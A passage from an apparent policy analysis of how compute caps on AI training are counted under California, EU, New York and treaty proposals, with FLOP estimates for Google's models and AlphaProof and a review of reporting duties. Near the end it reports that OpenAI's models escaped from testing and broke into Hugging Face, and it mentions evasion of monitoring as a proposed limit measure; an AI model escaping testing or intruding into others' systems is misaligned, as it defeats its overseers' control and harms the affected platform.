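Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed a different kind of limit in November 2026. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each laboratory would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much of the company's AI development is done by AI.

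In the same month, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. None of these proposals gives a limit in FLOP, so the estimates for Google's models can't be compared with them.

### What the rules count

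A compute cap needs a rule for which operations count toward it. Existing laws and proposals differ on this, but for most of Google's models the differences are too small to change whether the model exceeds a cap.

California adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally make a company responsible for a model it has modified if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For PaLM, that threshold is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even training PaLM on 26 billion more tokens to make Minerva took Google only about a tenth of the threshold.

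**Reinforcement learning** was a minor matter when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. A rule that counts only pretraining now leaves out a growing share of training compute, and Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. California's definition includes reinforcement learning by name. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts activities meant to improve a model before its release, which is broad enough to include reinforcement learning.

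**Synthetic data.** Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation toward training compute. California's definition doesn't mention it. The first version of New York's law could cover a small model because of the large model whose outputs it was trained on. Google probably trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on the predictions of a larger model. If that larger model had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, New York could have treated Flash as a frontier model too, even if Flash itself took only 3 × 10^24. The amendment removed that possibility.

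Neither California's definition nor Recital 111 addresses operations that chips repeat to save memory, but a literal reading of a limit on the operations used in training would include them. Counting them would raise PaLM's total from 2.5 to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below 10^25. If Google's chips had repeated the whole forward pass when training PaLM 2, its central estimate would rise from 7.3 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of 10^25.

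California's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", also means that an operation on short, imprecise numbers counts as much as one on long numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the operations its chips perform in an hour, so it would reach a cap in about half the time.

### AlphaProof under each rule

AlphaProof's total depends on the counting rule more than the other models' totals do. The rows below are cumulative. The ranges run from a TPU v5e at 10% utilization to a v5p at 40%.

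| What counts | Low (FLOP) | Central (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Caps exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and learning steps | – | 1.6 × 10^23 | – | 10^23 |
| Search during reinforcement learning | 2.7 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 10^23, possibly 10^24 |
| Gemini's writing of the practice problems | 4.4 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10^23, even odds at 10^24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's own training | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^24, possibly 10^25 |

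Recomputation would add at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it happens only during the backward pass in training, and search has no backward pass. AlphaProof's extra training for a single hard problem is also small, at most about 1% of the prover's total, if the training for each problem restarts from the same prover.

Under California's rule, the second row is the natural total, since the law counts reinforcement learning and the search produces the proofs the prover learns from. But the law wouldn't apply to the prover at any level of compute, because it covers only foundation models, which must be designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. AlphaProof's prover writes only proof steps in Lean.

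The EU's recital points to the third row, because Gemini generated the training problems. The prover would again probably be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in other specialized fields, including biology, audio and game-playing, and found none that a developer had publicly disclosed. The exemption for narrow models has therefore made little difference at that level so far.

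MIRI's draft treaty could have prohibited AlphaProof even if the prover's total was under 10^24 FLOP, because the treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The main reinforcement learning run took between 1.4 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would exceed that limit if the treaty's agency regarded it as post-training. If the agency regarded it as part of one long training process instead, AlphaProof would probably be under the 10^24 limit.

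The fourth row is the hardest to justify as a legal count. Recital 111 refers to generating data, not to training the model that generates it. If every model's total included the training of all the models that contributed text to it, the same operations would be counted many times. A cap would still have affected AlphaProof through Gemini. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, Google could not have trained Gemini 1.5 Pro and would have needed a weaker model, or people, to translate the million problems into Lean.

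### What developers must report, and who sees it

The AI Act requires a developer in the EU to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but confidentiality rules protect it. The Commission is also supposed to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. A model's presence on the list would suggest that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP but wouldn't prove it, because the Commission can also designate models for other reasons.

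These duties began in August 2025, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Google introduced all the general models in the comparison before the duties began, so there is no official figure for them under the law yet, and there may never be one for those that Google has withdrawn.

California requires developers to publish more, but not training compute. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. The revenue threshold was $100 million in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company that reports a model under this law in effect discloses that the model passed 10^26 operations or that the company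 chose to comply anyway.

The more sensitive reports, which cover critical safety incidents and the risks of a company's internal use of its models, go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Both kinds are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill digest reproduced by Sidley, so the public wouldn't see a compute figure even if a developer included one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. That evidence leaves out training compute, even though compute determines which models the law covers. Officials and outside researchers will have trouble judging whether 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold if they can't see where models fall around it.

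Independent audits might have helped, but the Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed a requirement for them that would have started in 2030. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it, after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The recommendations that Newsom's office released in November 2026 include mandatory independent testing throughout training. Assessors with that access could check a compute total without making it public.

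In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily reports how it allocates its compute among different activities. This is useful for judging a company's priorities, but calculating the total compute for one model would require a separate figure.

### What nondisclosure costs

The ranges are wider for the models Google disclosed less about. For PaLM, where Google published nearly everything, the high estimate is 1.5 times the low one. The ratio is 6 for PaLM 2, 9 for Ultra, 16 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30 for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Proposed caps are usually a factor of ten apart, so a 16-fold error often affects which caps a model exceeds, while a 1.5-fold error seldom does.

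This is less of a problem for regulators than for everyone else, because the Commission can ask a developer for its compute total instead of inferring it from test scores. Legislators who are choosing a level, and members of the public who want to know what a cap would have prevented, have only the outside estimates. They can say with confidence that a cap at 10^24 would have stopped the original Med-PaLM. Whether a cap at 10^25 would have stopped Med-PaLM 2 depends on whether the 3.6 trillion figure a reporter gave was really a count of tokens.

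Secrecy about training compute also makes the estimates for other models worse. Epoch AI can test its imputation method only on models with known compute, most of which have open weights. A few compute totals from Google would show whether the method's errors are similar for companies that don't release their weights.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep exact parameter and token counts secret, because these would help competitors, but settling the verdicts would take much less information. Google could resolve five of the seven undecided verdicts by stating, for each of its large models, whether training took more than 10^25 FLOP and whether it took more than 10^26. The other two concern 10^24, for Flash and for AlphaProof's prover, and the prover's would probably need only the type of chip and its average utilization. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about models it had released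 within the past year, when it said that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2023 and 2024, so disclosing this about them would tell competitors even less.
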